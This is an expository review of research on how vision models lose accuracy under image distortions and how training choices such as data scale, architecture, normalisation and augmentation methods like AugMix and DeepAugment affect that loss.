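Pre-trained models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose under the same transformation. For example, rotating photographs by random multiples of 45 degrees lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 24 points and CLIP's by 10. The two models differ in training data, design and preprocessing, so this comparison can't show which difference matters. Studies that change only one of these factors are more informative, though few isolate it completely.

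### Network size and the amount of training data

In 2021, Djolonga and colleagues varied network size and the number of pre-training images separately. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide, on 1 to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, a dataset about ten times the size of ImageNet. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on several kinds of shifted images, including ImageNet-C.

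Training the larger network on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as many steps as the shortest training, reduced its errors by 20 to 30 per cent on most of the shifted test sets. The longest training improved accuracy only with the full dataset, and with fewer images it gave lower accuracy than training for less than half as long. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the larger network removed 5 to 20 per cent of the errors. Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation images rose only slightly.

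Djolonga and colleagues cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 natural backgrounds to find out what the networks had become less sensitive to. The resulting dataset, SI-Score, varies an object's size, position or angle separately. The rotation images cover 18 angles, 20 degrees apart. Only the object turns, so the images have no blank corners.

Researchers divided a network's accuracy at each angle by its accuracy at its best angle. A network that scores 80 per cent at its best angle and 60 per cent at another has a ratio of 0.75 at the second angle. Raising both scores in proportion would leave that ratio unchanged. With more pre-training images, the ratios became more even across angles, especially in the larger network. The same happened for position, where accuracy near the edges of the picture caught up with accuracy at the centre, and for size, where objects covering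 10 to 20 per cent of the picture gained most. More data and a larger network therefore reduce sensitivity to rotation itself, although the tests used pasted objects, which are a simplified version of a tilted photograph.

Vision transformers show a similar pattern under noise. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 pre-trained models on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. The table compares six of these models, which share a patch size, an input resolution and a family of training recipes.

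| Transformer | Pre-training data | Clean | With noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | ImageNet-21k | 75.5 | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Small | ImageNet | 78.8 | 59.2 | 19.6 |
| Small | ImageNet-21k | 81.4 | 62.4 | 19.0 |
| Base | ImageNet | 79.2 | 62.2 | 16.9 |
| Base | ImageNet-21k | 84.5 | 71.2 | 13.3 |
| Large | ImageNet-21k | 85.8 | 76.6 | 9.2 |

With the larger dataset, each increase in network size reduced the accuracy loss. The extra data reduced it by 3.6 points for the base network but by only 0.6 for the small one. Djolonga and colleagues likewise found that more data helps if the network has enough capacity to use it.

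Compression makes a model smaller by storing each parameter in fewer bits. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) tested compression's effect on two models that describe images and answer questions about them: Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and SmolVLM2, with 500 million at 16 bits each. Erol blurred 100 images that both models had handled correctly, and each model then got 97 right. The 95 per cent interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test is too small to show whether one model loses more accuracy than the other.

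Erol also ran the 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights. It got 97 images right both before and after blurring, which Erol reads as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur. That conclusion seems too strong, because the compressed and uncompressed versions did equally well on the blurred images. The compressed version started at 100 only because Erol had chosen images it got right. The blur was also mild, because the kernel was only 5 pixels wide, which reduces the effective σ from a nominal 2 pixels to about 1.3.

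### The source of the training images

CLIP models are trained on captioned pictures from the web, so their training data differ from ImageNet in kind as well as amount. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models, used without further training, with 127 models trained on ImageNet or other data without captions. They tested the models on ImageNet validation photographs that annotators had labelled with factors such as unusual colour or pose, and compared each model's accuracy with the accuracy expected from its overall score.

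The CLIP models did better than the others on six of ten factors, including colour, texture and object size, but worse on pose and on partly visible objects. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from the LAION collection all followed the same trend. Models trained on OpenAI's own collection followed a different trend, doing better on pose and worse on shape. This suggests the source of the images affects which changes a model can handle, while the number of images mainly affects its overall accuracy. However, these factors are natural differences between photographs, and an unusually coloured car is a milder test than a 180-degree hue shift.

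CLIP's advantage depends on the kind of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than standard ImageNet models on newly collected photographs but not on two synthetic shifts.

Captions may not be necessary for CLIP's advantage on new photographs. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tested BiT, a network trained on JFT, Google's internal dataset of 300 million labelled images. The researchers matched BiT's original classes to ImageNet's without training it further, and it had about the same effective robustness as CLIP on ImageNetV2. Training on a large, varied dataset without fine-tuning on ImageNet was apparently enough.

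A larger dataset doesn't guarantee a more robust model. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with SigLIP, which has a different training objective, and with ALIGN, which was trained on over a billion image-text pairs, more than twice as many as CLIP. Its DeepBench framework uses a language model to choose corruptions that suit a given use, such as motion blur for driving. The available corruptions include rotation, blur and colour shifts, but the published averages combine these with noise, brightness and other corruptions.

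CLIP had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) in all six uses. On food photographs, SigLIP made 2.21 times as many errors as CLIP under corruption, but it was already much less accurate on clean images (53 per cent against CLIP's 86). Subtracting clean errors reduces the ratio to 1.20. Driving images provide better evidence of a real difference, because ALIGN was more accurate than CLIP on clean images (86 per cent against 74) but made 5 per cent more errors under corruption. Network size may explain part of CLIP's lead, since the CLIP model was a large transformer and the other two were base-sized.

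### Convolution or attention

Koddenbrock and colleagues also compared CLIP models that OpenAI trained on the same data but with different designs. The table shows a convolutional ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/16. Accuracy is averaged over classes, and both error scores are scaled so that a larger CLIP transformer scores 1. The relative error counts only the errors that corruption adds.

| Images | Clean, ResNet | Clean, ViT | mCE, ResNet | mCE, ViT | Relative errors, ResNet | Relative errors, ViT |
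|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 66 | 74 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 2.37 | 2.38 |
| Food | 73 | 81 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Industrial parts | 65 | 65 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.70 | 1.12 |
| Medical scans | 66 | 78 | 1.64 | 1.38 | 1.19 | 2.09 |
| Faces | 68 | 66 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 10.07 | 2.71 |
| Aerial | 70 | 80 | 1.65 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 1.31 |

The transformer has the lower mCE in every row, and Koddenbrock and colleagues conclude that transformers are substantially more robust. But its relative errors are clearly lower in only three rows, about equal in two and higher for medical scans, so much of its advantage comes from better accuracy on clean images. The transformer is also larger. A standard ViT-B/16 has about 87 million parameters, compared with about 26 million for a ResNet-50.

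Tu and colleagues, however, found that CLIP models with convolutional image networks were more stable than those with transformers under corruptions that follow the three-dimensional layout of a scene, such as blur that depends on distance from the camera. Under rotation, a transformer did better than ResNet-50 in one study and worse in another. These results don't support choosing either design for its general robustness.

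Smaller design choices can also matter. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s that differed only in how an early layer shrinks its feature maps. On noisy pictures of aircraft, accuracy was 27.3 per cent with max pooling and 43.1 per cent with average pooling. Averaging k values divides the variance of independent noise by k, whereas max pooling tends to select values that noise has increased. Average pooling probably doesn't help in the same way with blur, since anti-aliased networks, which also average neighbouring values, gained much more accuracy on noisy images than on most blurred ones.

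Higher input resolution improved accuracy on corrupted images in one study but not in another. A CLIP transformer that takes 336-pixel images made 3 to 15 per cent fewer errors under DeepBench's corruptions than the 224-pixel version. In Kim and colleagues' tests, raising the resolution of the small ImageNet-21k transformer from 224 to 384 pixels added 2.4 points of accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under noise stayed at about 62 per cent. The two studies used different corruptions, and in noisy images the extra pixels may mostly add more noise.

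### Normalisation constants

Channel normalisation divides each colour channel by a standard deviation σ. CLIP uses values between 0.26 and 0.28, while many transformers trained on labelled images use 0.5. Kim and colleagues argue that CLIP's smaller values make it more sensitive to noise. If a disturbance η changes the image x, the output of the whole system F changes by at most

‖F(x + η) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖η/σ‖ ≤ (L/σ_min) · ‖η‖

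where L is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its normalised input, and σ_min is the smallest of the three standard deviations. If L stays the same, replacing 0.5 with CLIP's smallest value, 0.261, makes this limit 1.91 times as high.

To test this, they fine-tuned the same pre-trained transformers on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset with each set of constants, then added noise to the test images. The table shows the models' accuracy on the noisy images. ImageNet's standard deviations are the smallest of the three sets.

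| Pre-trained weights | ImageNet constants | CLIP constants | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on LAION | 51.4 | 54.0 | 75.6 |
| CLIP, trained by OpenAI | 58.4 | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | 87.9 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

Changing CLIP's constants to 0.5 raised accuracy by 21.6 points for the LAION weights and 7.1 points for OpenAI's, without lowering accuracy on clean images. The OpenAI gain is less certain, because results with the new constants had a standard deviation of about 5 points across training runs. Even when all three models used the same constants, both CLIP models remained at least 11 points behind the supervised one, so the constants explain only part of CLIP's weakness.

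The inequality doesn't fully explain the gain either. Dividing by a smaller number increases the picture's contrast and the noise by the same factor, so the noise is no stronger relative to the picture. The supervised transformer's accuracy hardly changed when the constants did, which suggests that the effect depends on what a network learned in pre-training.

The inequality holds for any change in pixel values, including one caused by blur or a hue shift, but this experiment tested only noise. It also changed the constants before fine-tuning, so the weights could adapt. Changing them in a finished model would be a preprocessing error.

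### Texture, shape and colour

Models may lose different amounts of accuracy partly because they rely on different features of an image. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested whether models rely on shape or texture, using cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane drawn by a style-transfer program with the surface patterns of clocks. A model that answers "aeroplane" has followed the shape, and one that answers "clock" has followed the texture. A model's shape bias is the share of shape answers among all its shape and texture answers. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed the texture, while people mostly followed the shape, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these networks have a texture bias.

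Texture bias would explain why blur reduces accuracy so much. If a network identifies dogs by the fine pattern of their fur, blur removes most of the information it uses, even when the outline is still clear. Texture bias explains the effect of rotation less well, because fur looks much the same at any angle, yet ResNet-50 loses 26 points of accuracy on sideways photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a preference between conflicting cues doesn't show which cue a model relies on. For example, a network that can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur may choose the fur in a cue-conflict image because fur covers more of the picture. But if the fur pattern were removed from an ordinary photograph, the network could still recognise the cat from its outline.

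They also criticise the images and the procedure. The supposed textures still contained colours and recognisable pieces of objects, and they covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 broad categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

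| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

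The 6-by-6 shuffle leaves texture almost intact inside each piece, so a network that used only texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But the shuffle also creates false edges between the pieces, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

The comparison between the columns is less convincing, because the treatments differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements on ImageNet images, the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape information, while a bilateral filter of nearly the same strength left 52 per cent of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have reduced accuracy far more.

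Reducing texture lowered accuracy by a fifth for the ResNet-50 with basic training but by only 2 per cent for people. This supports part of the original finding, that the network depends more on fine surface detail than people do. The stronger claim that convolutional networks are texture-biased by nature does not hold, because modern training more than doubled the ResNet-50's score on the 6-by-6 shuffle and brought it close to the ViT's without any change in architecture.

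In the same measurements, a Gaussian blur with σ = 2 left 35 per cent of the texture but also removed a third of the shape information. A network that relies on either could therefore lose accuracy under blur, so a large loss doesn't prove that it relies on texture. A preference for shape also doesn't protect against every change, since training with stylised images barely improved accuracy under hue shifts.

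Which cues are useful also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on medical and aerial images. On most of the medical datasets, converting the images to greyscale did the most harm, and smoothing the texture did more harm on aerial images than on ordinary photographs. On five datasets of ordinary photographs, including Flowers-102, networks pre-trained on ImageNet lost little accuracy in greyscale. But an ordinary network that Lengyel and colleagues trained from scratch on flowers kept only a fifth of its accuracy under hue shifts. Pre-training may have given the first networks other features to use, but the difference could also arise because a wrong colour can mislead a network more than a missing colour.

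### How fine-tuning can erode robustness

Fine-tuning can reduce a pre-trained model's robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet and, after every pass through the data, measured their effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on new images exceeds what its accuracy on the original test set predicts. In networks pre-trained on large datasets, effective robustness rose at first and then fell. By the end of training, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, though some remained on two other sets of new images. Networks that started from random weights never gained much effective robustness.

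Accuracy on the shifted images did not fall during fine-tuning. According to the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, a model with 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet should score about 47 per cent on ImageNetV2, and one with 80 per cent should score about 69. If a network scores 60 per cent on ImageNet and 50 per cent on ImageNetV2 halfway through fine-tuning, and 80 and 69 per cent at the end, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 has risen by 19 points, but its effective robustness has fallen from 3 points to zero.

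Fine-tuning strengthens any feature that helps on the new training set, including features that work only there, so a network can stop using some of the more general features it learned before. The predictions fit this explanation. At its peak, the best network recognised about 10 per cent of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. After fine-tuning, its pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of the ordinary models.

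Forgetting the old task doesn't seem to fully explain why fine-tuned models lose effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69 to 39 per cent. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the new training data kept that accuracy at 63 per cent, but did not preserve more of the network's effective robustness. Changing the learning rate or training only the last layer also made little difference.

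The method of fine-tuning affects shape bias. Tu and colleagues measured a shape bias of 0.575 for a CLIP transformer (ViT-B/32) before fine-tuning and 0.401 after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet. When they continued CLIP's original training, which matches images with text, on the same ImageNet pictures, shape bias fell only to 0.561, so the pictures alone can't explain the larger drop. Fine-tuning at a higher resolution also lowered shape bias in a similar model, from 0.45 at 224 pixels to 0.33 at 384.

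Andreassen and colleagues tested only on separately collected images, not altered copies of existing ones, so their results don't show whether resistance to blur, rotation or hue shifts fades in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' tests with noise, CLIP transformers fine-tuned directly on ImageNet lost about 18 points, while those first trained on ImageNet-12k, a broader set of labelled images, lost about 15. This hints that a more varied intermediate training step may preserve some robustness.

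### Robustness at one strength and failure at another

Comparing models at a single distortion strength can also mislead readers about which model is more robust. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small convolutional networks on clean and slightly noisy images of handwritten digits. They compared ordinary training with more than 20 methods intended to improve robustness. For each method, they picked the three networks that did best on noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) and tested them at the next two noise levels.

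| Training method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |

CAD tries to make features independent of which training set an image came from, while Mixup trains on blends of images. CAD was slightly more accurate than Mixup at the first level, but more than 10 points behind two levels later. Selecting networks for their first-level results probably exaggerates the later drops a little, but that can't explain such a large reversal.

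The ranking also depended on the network. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training scored 97.4 per cent at the first level and 54.8 at the third, while Mixup scored 85.4 and 26.6.

Li and colleagues then asked whether training on a strong shift protects against milder ones. It generally did for noise, but it did not for rotation, where networks trained on upright digits and strongly rotated ones could do worse at the smallest angles than networks trained on upright digits alone. This is probably because a digit turned by 20 degrees is a different picture from one turned by 80, rather than a weaker version of it, so the training data must cover the angles in between.

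Whether pre-trained models were more accurate than networks trained from scratch also depended on the type and severity of the distortion. Li and colleagues froze the features of CLIP and ImageNet models and trained only a new last layer on clean digits. Both kinds of model were slightly less accurate than networks trained from scratch when the digits were rotated by small or moderate angles, and much more accurate at large angles. Even the lowest level of noise put a CLIP ResNet-50 more than 40 points further behind the same design trained from scratch.

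In another test, pictures from 15 ImageNet bird classes were shrunk and then enlarged, which removes fine detail much as blur does. CLIP and the ImageNet models were close in accuracy at first, but CLIP fell further behind as the pictures lost detail. The ImageNet models had an advantage because they had already learned those bird classes in pre-training.

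## Training on varied transformations to withstand unseen ones

Training a classifier on blurred, rotated or recoloured images works best when its developers know in advance how the images it sees in use will differ from the original training images. But a camera may produce noise, glare or streaks that the developers didn't anticipate.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how far such training carries over. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, such as dog and car, and trained nine ResNet-50s from scratch. They trained one on ordinary colour images and each of the others on a single kind of altered image, such as blurred, noisy or rotated by quarter turns. Each network classified images with the distortion it had trained on more accurately than people who saw the same images for 200 milliseconds.

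The networks did badly on most of the other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look very similar to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25 per cent) on the other.

Training on more varied images did not make networks robust to unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on eight of the nine image types, leaving out a different type of noise for each. Both did well on the eight types they were trained on, so one network can learn many distortions at once. But they scored 11 to 14 per cent on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

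Noise was among the hardest distortions for every network, so this test is severe. Training on camera shake did help VGG-16 with out-of-focus blur, so training on one distortion can help with a related one. The benefit doesn't seem to extend to other families of distortion, though. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pre-trained ViT-B/16 on Gaussian blur made it more accurate on new blurred images but did not change its accuracy on other families.

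### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from the idea that networks memorise fixed distortions. Their method therefore alters each training photograph differently every time:

1. Draw three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing its number of brightness levels. Where an operation has a strength, choose it at random.
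2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the photograph.
3. Average the three results with random weights that add up to one.
4. Blend this average with the original photograph in a random proportion.

Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 140, 60 and 100 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 108. If the original counts for 40 per cent of the final blend, the pixel ends up at 0.4 · 100 + 0.6 · 108 = 104.8. A long chain of operations can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending keeps it close to the original.

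The method makes two such blends of each photograph, and the network classifies all three versions. Training then minimises

L = CE(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where CE is the usual cross-entropy for the correct label y, p₀ holds the class probabilities for the original, and p₁ and p₂ hold those for the blends. The Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures disagreement:

JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)]

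Here M is the average of the three sets of probabilities, and KL measures how far each set is from M. With two classes, if the network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average for "dog" is 0.7 and JS is about 0.19. If all three sets are identical, JS is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, namely changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. They also used no noise or blur. The network is therefore trained on rotated images, but blur and hue shifts are new to it at test time.

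AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent. The corruption error fell from 82 to 70 for defocus blur, from 90 to 80 for frosted-glass blur, from 84 to 66 for motion blur and from 80 to 66 for zoom blur. On ImageNet-P's rotation sequences, the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix changed its predictions 32 per cent as often as AlexNet, compared with 53 per cent for the ResNet-50 trained without it.

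Most of the benefit comes from the random chains. On CIFAR-10-C, a network with standard training misclassified 26.9 per cent of the images. Training with a single random chain per image lowered the error rate to 17.0 per cent, blending several chains lowered it to 13.1, and adding the penalty for disagreement lowered it to 11.2.

AugMix does not reduce accuracy on clean images, but the network has to process three versions of every image during training. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained for 180 passes through ImageNet, starting from random weights. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports that adding Gaussian noise lowered AugMix's average error on corrupted images from 62.4 to 60.8 per cent.

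### DeepAugment, larger models and real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2021) introduced DeepAugment, which alters pictures in less predictable ways. It passes each training photograph through a network that outputs another picture, such as one built to enlarge or compress images, while randomly damaging that network, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The object usually remains recognisable, but its textures and colours change. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks to make two altered copies of ImageNet, then trained on these and the original together. This triples the number of training images and adds the one-off work of producing the copies.

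They compared augmentation with three other ways to improve a ResNet-50: a deeper network, pre-training on ImageNet-21k, and attention modules, which help the network relate distant parts of an image. They also collected Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". The table combines their main results. All figures except mCE are error rates in per cent, and the figure for synthetic blur is the average over ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

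| Model | Clean | mCE | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58 | 54.3 |
| Attention modules | 22.4 | 70.0 | 62 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-21k pre-training | 22.4 | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 74 | 71.6 |
| Stylised images | 25.4 | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 |
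| DeepAugment + AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the mCE by 23 points and raised the error on clean images by only 0.3 points. On a larger network, ResNeXt-101, the combination reached an mCE of 44.5, compared with 51.7 after pre-training on about a billion Instagram pictures. The Instagram model had a lower error on clean images, 17.8 per cent against 20.1.

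Every method that lowered the error on synthetic blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised the error on both. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as strong validation of synthetic tests, though the improvements were much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the error by 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur, close to the ratio that Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari found in blind people's photographs.

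On the real photographs, neither augmentation method on its own is clearly better than a deeper network or more pre-training data, either. The four models' error rates on real blur are within 0.6 points of one another, although their error rates on synthetic blur range from 54 to 59 per cent. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate on real blur has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the models could still differ modestly.

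Augmentation also helped with paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, where the two methods together lowered the error from 63.9 to 53.2 per cent. It barely helped when the test images came from a different country. A network trained to classify North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2 per cent of similar ones and 56.7 per cent of French ones, and AugMix lowered the French figure only to 55.4 per cent. Augmentation seems to help only with changes in texture and fine detail.

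### Does the training resemble the test?

Blur may not be an unseen change even when it is left out of the training operations, because other operations can produce it. Averaging a picture with a copy of itself shifted by one pixel gives exactly a two-pixel motion blur. AugMix often blends shifted copies, which may be why it helped more with motion and zoom blur than with defocus or frosted-glass blur.

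Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on overlaid copies of each CIFAR-10 image, using one type of operation at a time, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations such as shifts helped a lot, while colour operations did not help.

They then measured the resemblance between training operations and test corruptions. They represent a transformation t by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network:

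f(t) = average over images of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

where φ(x) is that layer's output for image x. For a training scheme that produces many random alterations a, and a corruption c, the minimal sample distance is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The formula uses only the closest alteration because a few similar examples seem to be enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

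They computed this distance for 512 training schemes, one for each combination of nine simple operations. For 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions, schemes with a smaller distance tended to give lower errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the same feature space, including sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. They chose severities at which an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the selection procedure before seeing how the augmentation methods performed. The table gives average error rates and the improvement over ordinary training.

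| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Noise in patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Adding noise to patches of the training images worked as well as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but only an eighth of the gain carried over to the new corruptions. More than half of the gain from AugMix and DeepAugment carried over, so varied training gives some protection against unfamiliar changes. Of five models that owe little of their robustness to augmentation, three had less error on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C and the other two had at most 1.1 points more, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

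Even these gains may be overstated. Much of AugMix's improvement was on a noise with scattered dark pixels, which resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise even though the measured distance between them is large. Without that noise and the checkerboards, AugMix had an error of 54.3 per cent, against 57.4 per cent for ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that how closely synthetic changes resemble natural ones could also explain why Taori and colleagues found little connection between robustness to the two, while Hendrycks and colleagues found a clear one. The two groups used different photographs, and synthetic blur, for example, resembles real blur more than it resembles a new camera angle.

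### Newer ways to train

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, add computer-generated pictures of each class to the training set. A style-transfer program gives some of the real and generated pictures the textures of paintings. Generated pictures often have unrealistic textures, so replacing those textures should leave the network with useful shapes to learn from. The method also uses TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen simple operation to an image. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and its last column gives accuracy under Mintun and colleagues' corruptions.

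| Training | Clean | 15 standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| AugMix | 62.4 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| Generated pictures only | 73.4 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Full method | 73.1 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

The full method doubled accuracy on the standard corruptions, a gain of 25 points, and raised clean accuracy by 11 points. The gain on the dissimilar corruptions was again smaller, at 14 points. Nearly all the gain in clean accuracy came from the generated pictures. Their generator was trained on ImageNet, which has far more photographs than Tiny ImageNet, so the method would probably help less when training on the whole of ImageNet. Siedel and colleagues tested only on small datasets. The method also increased the time for one pass through the training images from 33 to 86 seconds.

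Another method takes much less computation and changes the network's first filters early in training. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare the filters' responses to clean and corrupted copies of the same images during the first few passes. They keep the half whose responses change least and replace the rest with altered copies of the kept filters, shuffling the colour channels and then mirroring or transposing each copy. Training then continues as usual. The procedure adds about 0.3 seconds to a pass that takes 2,294 seconds.

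The method lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.7 to 74.5 per cent but improved its mCE from 76.7 to 72.4. With a modern training recipe, clean accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.5 per cent and the mCE improved from 66.5 to 61.5. On Mintun and colleagues' corruptions, the ordinary ResNet-50 improved by only 1.2 points. When Yang and colleagues combined the method with AugMix, the mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose slightly on the dissimilar corruptions.

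Shuffled and transposed filters respond to other colours and edge directions, so the method might also help with hue shifts and rotation, but the study's benchmarks contain neither. AugMix's benefit depends on the training set-up. AugMix alone lowered the mCE by 3.9 points in this study, compared with 11 to 12 in the two earlier studies.

### Starting from pre-trained weights

Most of these results come from networks trained from scratch, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. Someone who needs an ordinary 1,000-class classifier can instead download a network already trained this way. Mintun and colleagues, for example, used published weights for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. Training on generated and stylised pictures also works as fine-tuning. Siedel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, and 20 passes through Tiny ImageNet gave 62.0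 per cent accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 54.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean images rose from 87.9 to 88.5 per cent. Filter replacement, by contrast, happens at the start of training, so a finished classifier would have to be retrained to get the published results.

Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, designed their method for pre-trained weights. They make two copies of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The teacher copy stays fixed and processes clean images, while the student processes distorted versions and learns to produce the same features. The loss is

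L = L_image + L_patch + 50 · L_attention

The first two terms are squared differences between the student's and teacher's features, for the whole image and for each patch. The third compares how strongly the two networks weight each patch when they summarise the image. This stage needs only clean, unlabelled photographs that a program can distort.

After this stage, Alexis and colleagues fine-tuned the student on labelled, distorted images from 100 ImageNet classes. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 9 pixels, it reached 83.94 per cent accuracy, while a DINO model that went straight to fine-tuning on the blurred images reached 80.08. At σ = 5, the figures were 89.11 and 87.46. The simplest version of the method, which matches only the whole-image features, reached 83.56 per cent at σ = 9. The student's 25 extra passes through the distorted images may account for part of its lead over the DINO model.

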